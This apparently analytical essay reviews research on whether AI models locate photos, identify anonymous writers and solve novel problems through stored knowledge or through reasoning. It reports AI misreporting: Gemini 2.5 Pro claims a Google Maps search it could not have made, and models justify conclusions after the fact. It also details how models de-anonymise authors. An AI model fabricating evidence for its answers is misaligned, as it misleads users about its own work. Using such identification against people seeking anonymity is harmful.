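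Research on other visual tasks suggests the same. According to the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, text-based reasoning had not yet brought notable gains on a new set of visual problems. The team later added that Gemini 3 Pro did much better on these problems than earlier models. But in the test of locating places by Talreja and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, naming the right country for 90.4% of the 500 locations compared with 91.2%.

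### The long prompt and the newer models

Piper's long prompt tells the model to list raw observations before interpreting them, to draw up five candidates, and to try to disprove its favourite. If careful weighing of evidence were what o3 lacked, such instructions should have helped. Goedecke tested this on 200 photos from Wikimedia Commons, the nature site iNaturalist and Geograph, a collection of British and Irish landscapes. He also ran two newer models with a plain prompt:

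| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 83 km | 58 photos | 109 photos |
| o3, long prompt | 102 km | 59 photos | 99 photos |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163 km | 26 photos | 74 photos |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 157 km | 39 photos | 77 photos |

o3 did slightly better with the plain prompt on most measures. But it reasoned before answering in both runs, and for only about a second longer on average with the long prompt, so the comparison tests the instructions and provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps. o3 also may not have really followed the instructions, since that many steps should take more than an extra second.

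The newer models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are better than o3 at most tasks that require reasoning, yet their typical error was nearly twice as large. If o3's skill came mainly from general reasoning, the newer models should have been more accurate. Goedecke concluded that whatever made o3 good at this had not transferred to them. It could have been the training data, the way o3 processes images, or special practice of the kind that Kang suspected. But Goedecke doesn't report how much reasoning effort the newer models used, and a lower setting might account for part of the difference.

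Readers objected that all 200 photos were already public, so the models might have been trained on them. Goedecke replied that the models would have done better if they had, and a median error of 83 km makes it unlikely that they had memorised many of the locations. Using public photos could still make the test easier, because contributors to these sites often photograph the same places, and the training data may have included other photos of them.

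### Photos that no model can have stored

Unpublished photos allow a partial version of the test that uses subjects absent from training. Huang and colleagues used 60 photos that they had taken themselves and never put online, ten from each of six large cities. Averaged over the cities, GPT-4o named the right city 88% of the time, compared with 69% on Street View images of the same cities. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 77% and 69%. Instance memory can't explain the scores on the unpublished photos. Huang and colleagues thought their own photos were easier because they had a wider view and more context. That seems right, since a Street View car photographs whatever it passes.

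Huang and colleagues also compared Street View images from different years at the same 30 spots in Denver, Las Vegas and New York. The models correctly named the city in 79.2% of answers for images from 2014, 84.6% for 2019 and 82.5% for 2024. They say the 2024 images were too recent for GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro to have seen in training. If the models had relied on stored copies, accuracy should have dropped sharply for the 2024 images, but it fell by only about two points.

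Both checks rule out the possibility that the model stored copies of the pictures, but not that it knew the places. All nine cities are among the best documented in the world, and a model could have learned what their streets look like from millions of other photos. Few people have that knowledge, though. In a separate comparison on 100 of the Street View images from around the world, university students named the right city 1.7% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 64.3% of the time.

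The best evidence against a crude version of the sceptics' view comes from places that look like somewhere else. One of Alexander's readers gave o3 a picture of Tianducheng, a Chinese housing development that imitates Paris and has its own Eiffel Tower, and o3 located it correctly. A model that just matched the most striking feature to the place most often associated with it would have answered "Paris". Huang and colleagues found something similar with Chinatowns in six cities, which share red lanterns and Chinese lettering. GPT-4o named the right city every time in New York and Sydney, 97% of the time in Lima and 57% in Johannesburg.

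So the models can let less obvious clues outweigh a dominant one, but this doesn't show that they worked out the answer after seeing the picture. Tianducheng is famous for being a copy, and many people have photographed it, so o3 could already have learned what the copy looks like. GPT-4o's success with the Chinatowns shows that a model without extended reasoning can make such distinctions. A replica that nobody had photographed or written about would be a much better test of reasoning, if its surroundings contained enough evidence to tell it from the original.

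### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

GeoRC's main purpose is to judge explanations. Three players from GeoGuessr's top division, including the 2025 world champion, wrote down the evidence they used at each location, for a total of 800 explanations. Talreja and colleagues asked nine models for theirs and had a language model compare the two point by point. Precision (P) measures how well the expert's explanation supports the model's points, and recall (R) how well the model's explanation covers the expert's. A combined score, F1, is high only if both are:

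F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The experts' explanations averaged only 56.7 when scored against one another, because good players don't all mention the same things. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 43.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.4. As a baseline, Talreja and colleagues had a language model invent explanations from the name of the place without seeing the picture, and these scored 18.1. Meta's Llama 3.2 scored only slightly higher, at 24.0. It still named the right country for 58% of the locations, so its explanations are unlikely to be a good account of how it did so.

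Accuracy and explanation also came apart among the stronger models. GPT-4.1 had the best explanations of the five commercial models but was the least accurate, more than 13 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The champion was right about the country 97.3% of the time on 150 of the locations, so the best models were closer to him in accuracy than in explanation. (The players sometimes used extra information, such as the game's compass, that the models did not have.)

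These scores have two weaknesses. The language model that judged the explanations typically differed from human graders by about 12 points on a single explanation. That is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4.1 and the experts, although random errors should largely cancel out over 800 comparisons. More importantly, a low score shows only that a model's explanation differs from an expert's. If a model recognised Norway from the overall colour of the light, an accurate explanation of how it did so would score badly.

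Gemini 2.5 Pro invented evidence for one of its answers. It correctly placed a street in Ukraine, but claimed that a search on Google Maps had confirmed the exact village, even though it had no access to any tools. Talreja and colleagues found that the models tended to jump to a conclusion and use the remaining steps to justify it. The models also overlooked small details that the human players used, such as distant snow poles in Norway, possibly because they process images at reduced resolution.

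Huang and colleagues noticed the opposite mismatch, in which the stated evidence was true but far too weak to support the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote of one street that the vegetation and sun suggested the tropics, that the architecture might be African, and that no signs or number plates were clearly visible. It then correctly named Kano, Nigeria. The researchers suspected that such answers come from prior knowledge of places instead of reasoning about the image. Kano is one of Nigeria's largest cities, so the answer could also have been a lucky guess. But o3's explanation for Piper's beach, which cited tan sand and a grey sky, fits the same pattern.

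EarthWhere measured how often the models' written reasoning used clues that people had confirmed were visible in the photo. Using more of the important clues correlated only weakly with better answers (0.12 to 0.39 across models, and 0.22 for o3). GPT-5, which shows users only a summary of its reasoning, had the lowest figures. Qian and colleagues also gave four models the photo with up to three of the clues described in words, and scores generally rose. Those models evidently had the stored knowledge to interpret the clues but had missed them in the photo or failed to use them. This supports the view that reasoning works on stored knowledge, though the difficulty here seems to be seeing the clue.

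Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBiaset*, altered photos instead of judging the systems' explanations. They used an image generator to add a person to each of 329 photos with known coordinates, varying the person's apparent race, gender and clothing. The background, and therefore the right answer, stayed nearly the same. They tested seven systems, some specialised photo locators and some general models with public weights. When the person's apparent origin didn't match the region, the share of photos that a system placed within 2,500 km of the correct location fell by 16% to 47% of its original value. For some groups, adding a person who matched the region made the guesses more accurate.

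A person's appearance is a clue to where an ordinary photo was taken, so even an ideal reasoner would give it some weight. It should count for very little when a landmark in the background identifies the location, yet accuracy also fell on edited photos with recognised landmarks. The systems had apparently learned which people and places tend to appear together, and gave this association more weight than much better evidence. Editing also altered the backgrounds slightly, but a control experiment with masked images suggested that this did not fully explain the drop. Niccoli and colleagues did not test o3 or other large commercial models, which may be less affected by such distractions. Testing one of those models on the same edited photos at several effort settings would show whether reasoning corrects the mistake.

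## Evidence from identifying writers and their traits

Writing allows a more direct test of exposure than photographs do, because researchers can ask a model to rate its familiarity with someone before showing it any of that person's writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with how often recent models could name the author of an unsigned text.

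### One text and no list of suspects

Each model received a single text and a prompt that asked who wrote it. The prompt included no candidates or writing samples, and the model could not search the web. The model had to give its best guess at a name (or a username, for Reddit comments), quote the passages it relied on and state a confidence between 0 and 1. Desai and colleagues sent most of the texts through the API. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text by that person. It is therefore as reasonable to suspect leaked account details with texts as it was with Piper's beach photo.

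The study used 18,677 texts that should not have been in the models' training data. Some had never been public, and the others appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, came out in November with a knowledge cutoff of June. Such cutoffs generally don't cover the later stages of training, so Fable could have been trained on some of the online texts. Its results on the private texts are therefore safer evidence.

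Most of the private texts were reviews for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. The 15,136 reviews came from 3,342 researchers. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the paper who had co-chaired the conference programme, ran these experiments himself so that his co-authors never saw the reviews. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, compared with 48.8% for Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

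These figures count reviews, so someone who wrote six of them counts six times. They also allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable's score is 50.1%, still far above the roughly 0.03% expected from guessing at random from the full list of reviewers. The models didn't have that list, and even someone who did would need about 11.7 bits of evidence to pick out the right person.

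Fable also named the reviewer for 78% of 90 published reviews from the *Nature* journals and the commenter's account for 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments. Its stated confidence helped predict whether an answer was right. On the texts published after September, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right.

### How well the model knows the writer

To measure familiarity, Desai and colleagues gave a model only a name or username, had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged two independent ratings. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of the stories by people it rated very familiar, 20% of those by people it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown writers, though that last result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. On the ICML reviews, Fable's accuracy rose steadily from 0% for reviewers it rated 0 to 76% for those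 it rated 3.

The ratings need an outside check because they come from the same model that names the writers. One check is the number of ratings an author's books have on Goodreads, a site for readers. Fable identified the writer for 4% of stories by authors with no Goodreads profile, half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 15 by authors with more than a million. On Reddit, its accuracy was 2% for people who hadn't posted in the forum in question over the past year and 69% for those with more than 500 posts there.

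Opus 5.5's own rating predicted its success better than posting activity did. In a random pair of one account that Opus identified and one that it didn't, the identified account had the higher rating 89% of the time and the higher activity 78% of the time (counting ties as half). For ICML reviewers, the best outside measure was how often their names appear near the names of machine-learning conferences in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Its correlation with Fable's success was only 0.31, but Dolma is not Anthropic's training data.

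We would expect these results if exposure determined which writers a model can recognise, but other factors could also contribute. Famous novelists, for example, may write more distinctively than unknown ones. Fable also identified the author of 79% of comments in a forum on the programming language C++, but only 13% in one where people put questions to anthropologists. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI developers may have included more programming forums in their training data, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

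### What reasoning effort added

Desai and colleagues then varied the models' reasoning effort on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table shows the percentage of the time each model named the right account at its lowest and highest settings. Argon's lowest setting had no written reasoning.

| How well the model said it knew the account | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
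| Not at all | 0.0 → 7.7 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 4.8 → 8.4 |
| A little | 8.0 → 38.2 | 11.2 → 33.6 | 27.6 → 40.0 |
| Moderately | 69.7 → 84.9 | 61.0 → 76.0 | 57.4 → 64.2 |
| Very well | 88.1 → 89.0 | 76.0 → 87.8 | 70.5 → 81.5 |

More effort made no real difference to Fable's accuracy on the accounts it knew very well. On those it knew a little, accuracy rose 30.2 points, from 8.0% to 38.2%. Desai and colleagues also report a gain of 35.8 points, from 8.4% to 44.2%, in a paired comparison on 19 accounts. That comparison presumably leaves out comments that lacked an answer at one of the two settings. Either way, the gain amounts to about six or seven accounts, and most of it appeared only between the high and maximum settings.

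Some of the gain may come from Fable answering more often rather than reasoning better. This comparison ran the Claude models through Claude Code, where Fable often gives no answer. Across all 1,258 Reddit comments, it left 323 unanswered through Claude Code, but only 14 through the API. If Fable guessed more often at higher effort, its accuracy would rise even if it inferred nothing more from the text. But this would not explain why Argon, a Google model, also improved.

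Whether more effort helps most with slightly familiar accounts also depends on the measure. With more effort, Opus gained 22 points on slightly familiar accounts and 12 on very familiar ones. But it made far fewer errors on the very familiar accounts to begin with, and more effort removed about half of those errors, compared with a quarter of its errors on the slightly familiar accounts. For Argon, more effort removed 37% of errors on very familiar accounts and 17% on slightly familiar ones. Only Fable improved more on the slightly familiar accounts by both measures.

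Of the three views, these results best fit the one that reasoning searches and combines stored knowledge, with storage contributing most. Among accounts that Argon had some stored knowledge of, it named the right one 54% of the time without written reasoning and 63% at high effort. Most of its successes therefore probably came from a direct mapping from prose to person, learned in training. But storage alone probably doesn't explain Fable's large improvement on little-known accounts at higher effort, provided the improvement holds up in a bigger sample. That improvement makes sense if Fable's stored knowledge of these people was weak and it needed a search to retrieve it, much as reasoning helps models recall obscure facts.

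The failures with unknown writers are weak evidence against the view that a strong reasoner needs few observations. A Reddit comment rarely contains its author's username, so someone who has never seen the username can't deduce it from the comment, however intelligent they are. Fable named 7.7% of the accounts it had rated as unfamiliar, presumably because it had come across them before. A fair test of that view would need to supply the names and enough of each person's writing to tell them apart.

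### Recognising a person in a new text

The ICML reviews had never been public, so Fable can't have been using instance memory, that is, looking up stored copies of them. But many of the reviewers had published papers under their own names, from which a model could learn what they work on, which results they like to cite and how they phrase an objection. These are learned regularities about one person. In Bayesian terms, the new review provides the clues, and the old papers show how often this researcher produces such clues compared with other people.

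An imitation experiment suggests that models store something more like a profile of a writer than a collection of their texts. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a username and the name of a forum, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then showed each comment to Opus without the username. Opus recognised the target of at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts (45%) that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that met neither condition. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not fool a human reader.

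Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, tested on a small scale whether such regularities carry over from one text to another. They trained models on sentences of 20 to 50 words from two novels by each of 27 authors from the 19th and early 20th centuries, then tested them on sentences from a third novel by each author. The two best models named the right author roughly 24% of the time, about 6.5 times the rate expected by chance. They did better on new sentences from the training novels, so part of what they had learned was specific to those books. Hicke and Mimno also concluded that Llama-3, one of these two models, drew on text it had memorised before the experiment, whereas Flan-T5, the other, mostly learned the authors' styles during it. Punctuation, capital letters and word order all helped to identify authors.

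Subject matter can also identify a writer, which is less surprising than identification by style because anyone who follows a field knows roughly who works on what. Desai and colleagues separated subject matter from style using 34 new papers on language technology. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named at least one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given the keywords and 53% when given the title and abstract. When Opus received the full text and had to say who wrote it, it named an author for 76% of the papers. The full text contained more technical detail and references as well as more of the authors' prose, so the improvement may not be due to style alone.

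They also had Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. On 398 private reviews from six researchers, the accuracy of Opus and Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%. On papers, Opus's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Style therefore seems to matter a lot in reviews and much less in papers, whose content already narrows the likely authors to a few specialists. The rewriting was not perfect, so some of the remaining accuracy could come from style.

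Reviewers can also reveal who they are by citing their own work, but only 106 of the 1,559 published reviews in the study contained such citations. Fable named the reviewer for 80% of those reviews and 17% of the others. The rate for the others is lower partly because about half of the published reviews appeared to be AI-written, and the models almost never named the people responsible for those.

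The models' reasons were mostly sensible, unlike the ones that Piper called nonsense. For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable named the right reviewer with 27% confidence, citing the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. Desai and colleagues extracted factual claims from four models' explanations of ICML reviews and had Argon check them with Google Search. Argon found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it assessed. But even true claims may have played no part in a model's answer. One could test this by changing the British spelling in the review and seeing whether Fable's answer changes.

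### Poets whom the models had never read

In *Neo-Classic*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the fair test. They collected 1,406 poems that 30 living poets, mostly students and young scholars, had written in the strict forms of classical Chinese verse. In one task, a model had to say which of four poets wrote a given poem. Because the poets appeared under invented names, the model couldn't recall anything about them and had to rely on samples of their work in the prompt. For comparison, it also had to attribute poems from the Tang dynasty (618–907), which are widely available online with their authors' names. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

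| | Tang poems (%) | New poems, with three samples per poet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 72.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0 | 32.0 |
| Human experts | no figure | 65.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, both from Chinese companies, scored much higher than the other two models on the Tang poems. They lost that lead on the new poems, where all four models scored between 32% and 39%. The most likely explanation is that the two Chinese models had stored more about Tang poetry but were no better than the others at picking up an unfamiliar poet's style from a few samples.

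The drop from 84% to 37% doesn't measure memorisation alone. A model may remember a Tang poem and its author, so the two columns test different abilities. The new poems may also be harder to tell apart, because their writers belong to university poetry societies and use the same forms, often on the same classical themes, whereas the Tang set includes ten of the most celebrated poets in the language. The experts scored 65%, so the samples contained more information than the models extracted. But the experts were university poetry enthusiasts and may have been familiar with how these poets write. We can't tell how much any familiarity helped, because Zhang and colleagues report no expert score on the Tang poems.

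The models' knowledge of the rules of verse carried over to new poems much better than their knowledge of poets. In another task, the models saw one line of a couplet and chose its partner from four options. The two lines have to match in grammar and meaning, whoever wrote them. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.4% on Tang couplets and 72.1% on new ones. The experts scored 97% on the new ones.

These results suggest that the 2024 and 2025 models Zhang and colleagues tested could not make up for missing exposure by reasoning from a few samples. Human experts were far better at this, though they had years of reading experience. Much stronger models have appeared since, and running the same task on Fable 5.2 at several effort settings would show whether the experts still do better.

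### Replications with Opus 4.7 and failures with Opus 4.8

After Piper's report, many people tried the test on their own writing. Gwern.net's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists several reports of Opus 4.7 identifying a writer. "Truesight" is what some online communities call this ability, and stylometry is the statistical study of writing style.

One self-described minor blogger cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor" and used incognito mode. He wrote two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject on which he thought the training data might contain three tiny comments by him. Opus 4.7 named him, but it didn't when he gave it only the introduction to his question, so the paragraphs must have helped. Another forum user submitted a piece of unpublished fiction that was about 40% AI-written and didn't resemble their published fiction, and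 Opus named them on the first attempt.

Other users had less success. One said that identification worked only for pieces whose subject was obviously connected to their public profile. Another reported four successes and four failures. The successes seemed to depend on content, and the pieces that failed were in the writer's usual style. Some prompts also contained clues. One user began by asking about Claude's "truesight" abilities. Few people outside a small group of forums would use that word, so it narrows the set of likely authors before the model has read any of the sample.

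In late May 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, and several users found that it was worse at identifying writers. It refused the blogger's request much more often, and when it did guess, it was wrong every time. A second user needed four rounds of persuasion to get any names, and the right one wasn't among the first twenty. Opus 4.7 had answered the same prompt correctly without persuasion. But Opus 4.8 had earlier identified this user from 500 words of an unpublished post with the most obvious clues removed.

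One explanation from forum users is that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 to refuse, perhaps to protect people who need anonymity. One user thought some of Claude's failures looked suspicious because its reasoning would keep returning to the right profession and companies before it said it had no idea. Refusal training easily explains the refusals, but it explains the wrong guesses only if the model was withholding a name it could have given.

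Alternatively, the model may have lost some of the ability. A user pointed out that Opus 4.8 also scored lower than its predecessor on an unrelated benchmark, and another speculated that Anthropic had trained it on more AI-generated text and less human writing. The model's success with the unpublished post shows that it kept at least some of the ability.

A third explanation is that Opus 4.7 relied more on topic than on style. That would account for its mixed record across samples, but it can't explain why a newer model fails on a sample that the older one got right, since the topic is the same for both.

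Nobody has run a large enough test to decide between these explanations, and Desai and colleagues did not test Opus 4.8 on naming people. Their results do show that refusals can depend heavily on how people access a model, as with Fable in Claude Code and through the API. They also make a lasting loss of ability unlikely, because the later Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 declined less than 2% of the time through the API and were often right.

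*Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark of such abilities, suggests getting around refusals by giving the model a fixed set of answers and measuring the probability it assigns to each, rather than asking an open question. If Opus 4.8 assigned a high probability to the right name but still declined to say it, refusal training would be the better explanation.

### What a text reveals about a stranger

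A model can't name a writer who is absent from its training data, but it may still be able to infer the writer's traits from the text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had language models infer personal details, such as age, location and income, from online comments, a task that didn't require stored knowledge about the commenters.

*Truesight* explains why a model would learn to do this. The model is trained largely to predict the next word, which depends on who is writing. An economist, a schoolchild and a Ukrainian engineer will continue the same sentence differently, so working out which of them is writing improves the prediction, even if nobody ever asks the model about the author.

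To infer a stranger's traits from a clue, a model has to rely on how common that clue is among other people. In an invented example, 10% of a forum's users are British, and 90% of the British users write "colour", compared with 15% of everyone else. If a comment contains that spelling, the odds that its writer is British rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a probability of 40%. If the comment also mentions "sixth form", a phrase that 20% of the British users and 1% of the others would use in such a discussion, the odds rise another twentyfold and the probability reaches 93%. Income estimates work the same way, since a model that has inferred someone's job and city can only go by what people in that job typically earn there.

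Hicke and Mimno's second experiment measured a group regularity, though in books instead of personal details. It used 30 novels by 30 different authors in five genres and held back one novel from each genre, so the experiment's own training included nothing by those five authors. From a single sentence, the two best models identified the genre roughly half the time, about 2.5 times as often as chance. However, the models' original training may have included these famous books. Changes to punctuation and capital letters made authors harder to recognise but seemed to make no difference to identifying genre, as one would expect if those habits are personal and many writers share a genre's conventions.

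Later research on real people is more limited. *Truesight* reports that Wen and colleagues showed models can predict facts about authors from writing samples better than people can. According to Desai and colleagues, Lermen and colleagues (2026) worked in the other direction, using traits to identify people. They gave models web search and pools of candidates to match users across platforms. A model with those tools can read someone's writing after it is asked to identify them, so it succeeds through new observations.

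Inferences from groups predictably fail when a person is unusual for their group. An American who went to school in London would look British in the example above, and more reasoning about the two clues would not correct the mistake without further evidence. In the photographs that Niccoli and colleagues edited, the systems similarly gave too much weight to the apparent origin of a person in the foreground. Inferences about writers could fail in the same way when someone's age or background is unusual for their job or interests.

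A model can also appear to have this ability when the text states the fact outright or mentions a local company, or when the model recognises a well-known author and recalls the rest. *Truesight* therefore proposes to recruit private individuals whose writing is not online, mask all names and places, and paraphrase the texts. If a model could still tell where the writers grew up, it would have to be using subtler patterns in the language. No data had been collected when the proposal was written. To show what reasoning adds, such a study would also have to vary the model's effort setting and include people with unusual combinations of traits, for whom the most common answer would be wrong.

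## Problems whose answers are absent from the training data

The photos and texts in those experiments were new to the models, but the models already knew most of the places and many of the writers. A stricter test uses problems whose answers the models could not have stored. In a derivation, such as a proof, the premises determine the answer and the model only has to work it out. In an unfamiliar game, the model has to discover the rules by trying things and watching what happens. To find a law of nature, the model has to start from limited observations, which usually fit many different laws. A model could do well at one kind of problem and badly at another, because each depends on observation to a different degree.

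### Deriving consequences from given premises

A counterfactual task takes a familiar procedure and changes one of its assumptions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) used eleven such tasks, including addition in unusual number bases. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 46 and 35, one adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, writes down 2, carries 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The answer is 82, whereas in base 10 it is 81. Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums. Models of the time, including GPT-4, did much worse under the changed assumptions than under the usual ones, though they didn't fail completely. They had evidently learned part of the general procedure, along with a lot that worked only for the version common in their training data.

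That result is now mainly of historical interest. Base-9 sums would be a poor test of a current model because a developer can generate millions of them for training. Problems that supply all the premises, or whose answers were unpublished or unknown, are better tests.

In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2025) deleted part of a recorded GPS track and gave a model the surrounding road network as text, including each road's direction and the roads it met. The model chose a sequence of roads to fill the gap, then wrote out coordinates along them. The score, out of 100, reflects how much of the true route and the model's route lay within 10 metres of each other. On long gaps, GPT-4.1 scored 58.1, close to Google Maps (60.0) and far above a straight line (25.0). A specialised model trained on vehicle tracks scored only 10.2 because the test came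 from regions absent from its training data. On short gaps, a straight line did almost as well as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may have known some of the cities, but it didn't need that knowledge because the prompt contained the roads.

Models can now also solve problems that need longer derivations. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) presents a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, that it then solved the last problem no AI had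 solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to only about 9% of the sound ones.

One reason to doubt this result is that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch held some back. That doubt doesn't apply to problems that nobody had solved. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, two of which had been unsolved for 56 years. The solution to an "open" problem occasionally turns up in a forgotten paper, but that is unlikely to explain all nine.

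Theoretical physics has similar examples. The Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger had been stuck on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger and his colleagues then spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up. In a separate test, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* ("Will AI achieve a breakthrough in physics?"). Some of its answers differed from the experts' solutions, and when the experts checked, they found small errors in their own calculations.

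Low scores on such tests can also be misleading. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that physicists in a Yale-led project re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Only 12 contained a physics error by the model. The others were marked wrong because of problems such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and bad grading. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, but thinks it is unclear whether AI can do the earlier work of building a model to explain something confusing.

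Mathematics needs no new observation because the axioms already rule out every case in which a theorem is false, and a proof shows that they do. Someone who accepts the axioms therefore has all the evidence and lacks only computation, which test-time reasoning supplies. DeepMind's systems also used Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so they could discard their mistakes without new observations. AlphaGo Zero had a similar advantage because it was given the rules of Go. The gluon result also required no new observation, since Strominger's group took the theory as given and worked out its consequences.

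Mathematical proof can't show whether a theory describes our universe. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, points out that a mathematically consistent theory can perfectly describe a universe that isn't ours.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches the same difficulty through statistics. Suppose that 30 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once. The Good–Turing formula puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at about 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. The paper applies this kind of estimate to facts missing from a model's training data. Any discovery must be among those missing facts, but a model's hallucinations, the false statements it presents as true, are also absent from the data. The paper assumes that discoveries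 lie on a small frontier of conjectures with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and concludes that even this frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from hallucinations. A proof can separate them in mathematics, but most claims about the world have to be checked by observation.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can learn rules by looking. It replaces Chollet's earlier ARC puzzles with small video games. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few kinds of action, but it isn't told what the actions do or how to win. In an invented example, one key might move a blue square, and a door might open only after the square has touched a yellow cell. To find this out, the agent has to press each key, compare the grid before and after, guess a rule and then do something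 that would expose a wrong guess.

People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need, so it measures how efficiently the agent learns as well as whether it wins. The revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time of release, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026).

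The same model also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its actions and manages the record of what has happened. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and so allows a fair comparison. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing that record. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

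The 37-point gap therefore shows how much Astra's performance depends on how the surrounding software handles its earlier observations, rather than progress over time. A long game produces more frames than a model can conveniently keep in its context. If the software drops the frame in which the yellow cell opened the door, the agent may have to discover the rule again. So the 99.9% is a good measure of what OpenAI's whole system can do, but a poor basis for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

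With either harness, Astra succeeds by gathering observations. Unlike Yudkowsky's AI watching an apple fall, it can choose what to observe. A well-chosen action can rule out half of the possible rules, but an action that would have the same result under all of them provides no evidence, however often Astra repeats it. A good reasoner can therefore learn from far fewer observations than a careless one, but it still needs some when the game's rules could be anything.

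Some laboratories now let models gather real-world observations in the same way. The News International describes a Yale experiment in which Claude controls the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects the resulting data. One night's run can produce as much as a person would in a week.

How new the games are to the models is disputed. ARC Prize keeps its test games private but publishes others, and a developer could build thousands more like them and reward a model for winning, much as Kang suspected OpenAI of doing with GeoGuessr. There is a precedent for training on ARC's public material. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles for the original ARC benchmark. This was allowed, but if intelligence is the efficiency of learning, as Chollet proposes, a score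 achieved after heavy practice is weaker evidence of intelligence.

However, practice can't teach a model the rules of a game it has never seen. It can teach a general method of exploring and conventions that many games share, such as keys that open doors. The rise in the score since March could reflect either of these, or a more general improvement in reasoning. Researchers could test this by designing games that share no conventions with the public ones and measuring how far the score drops. If it stayed near 62.7%, Astra would have learned a method that works on unfamiliar rules, though the method itself would still have come from training.

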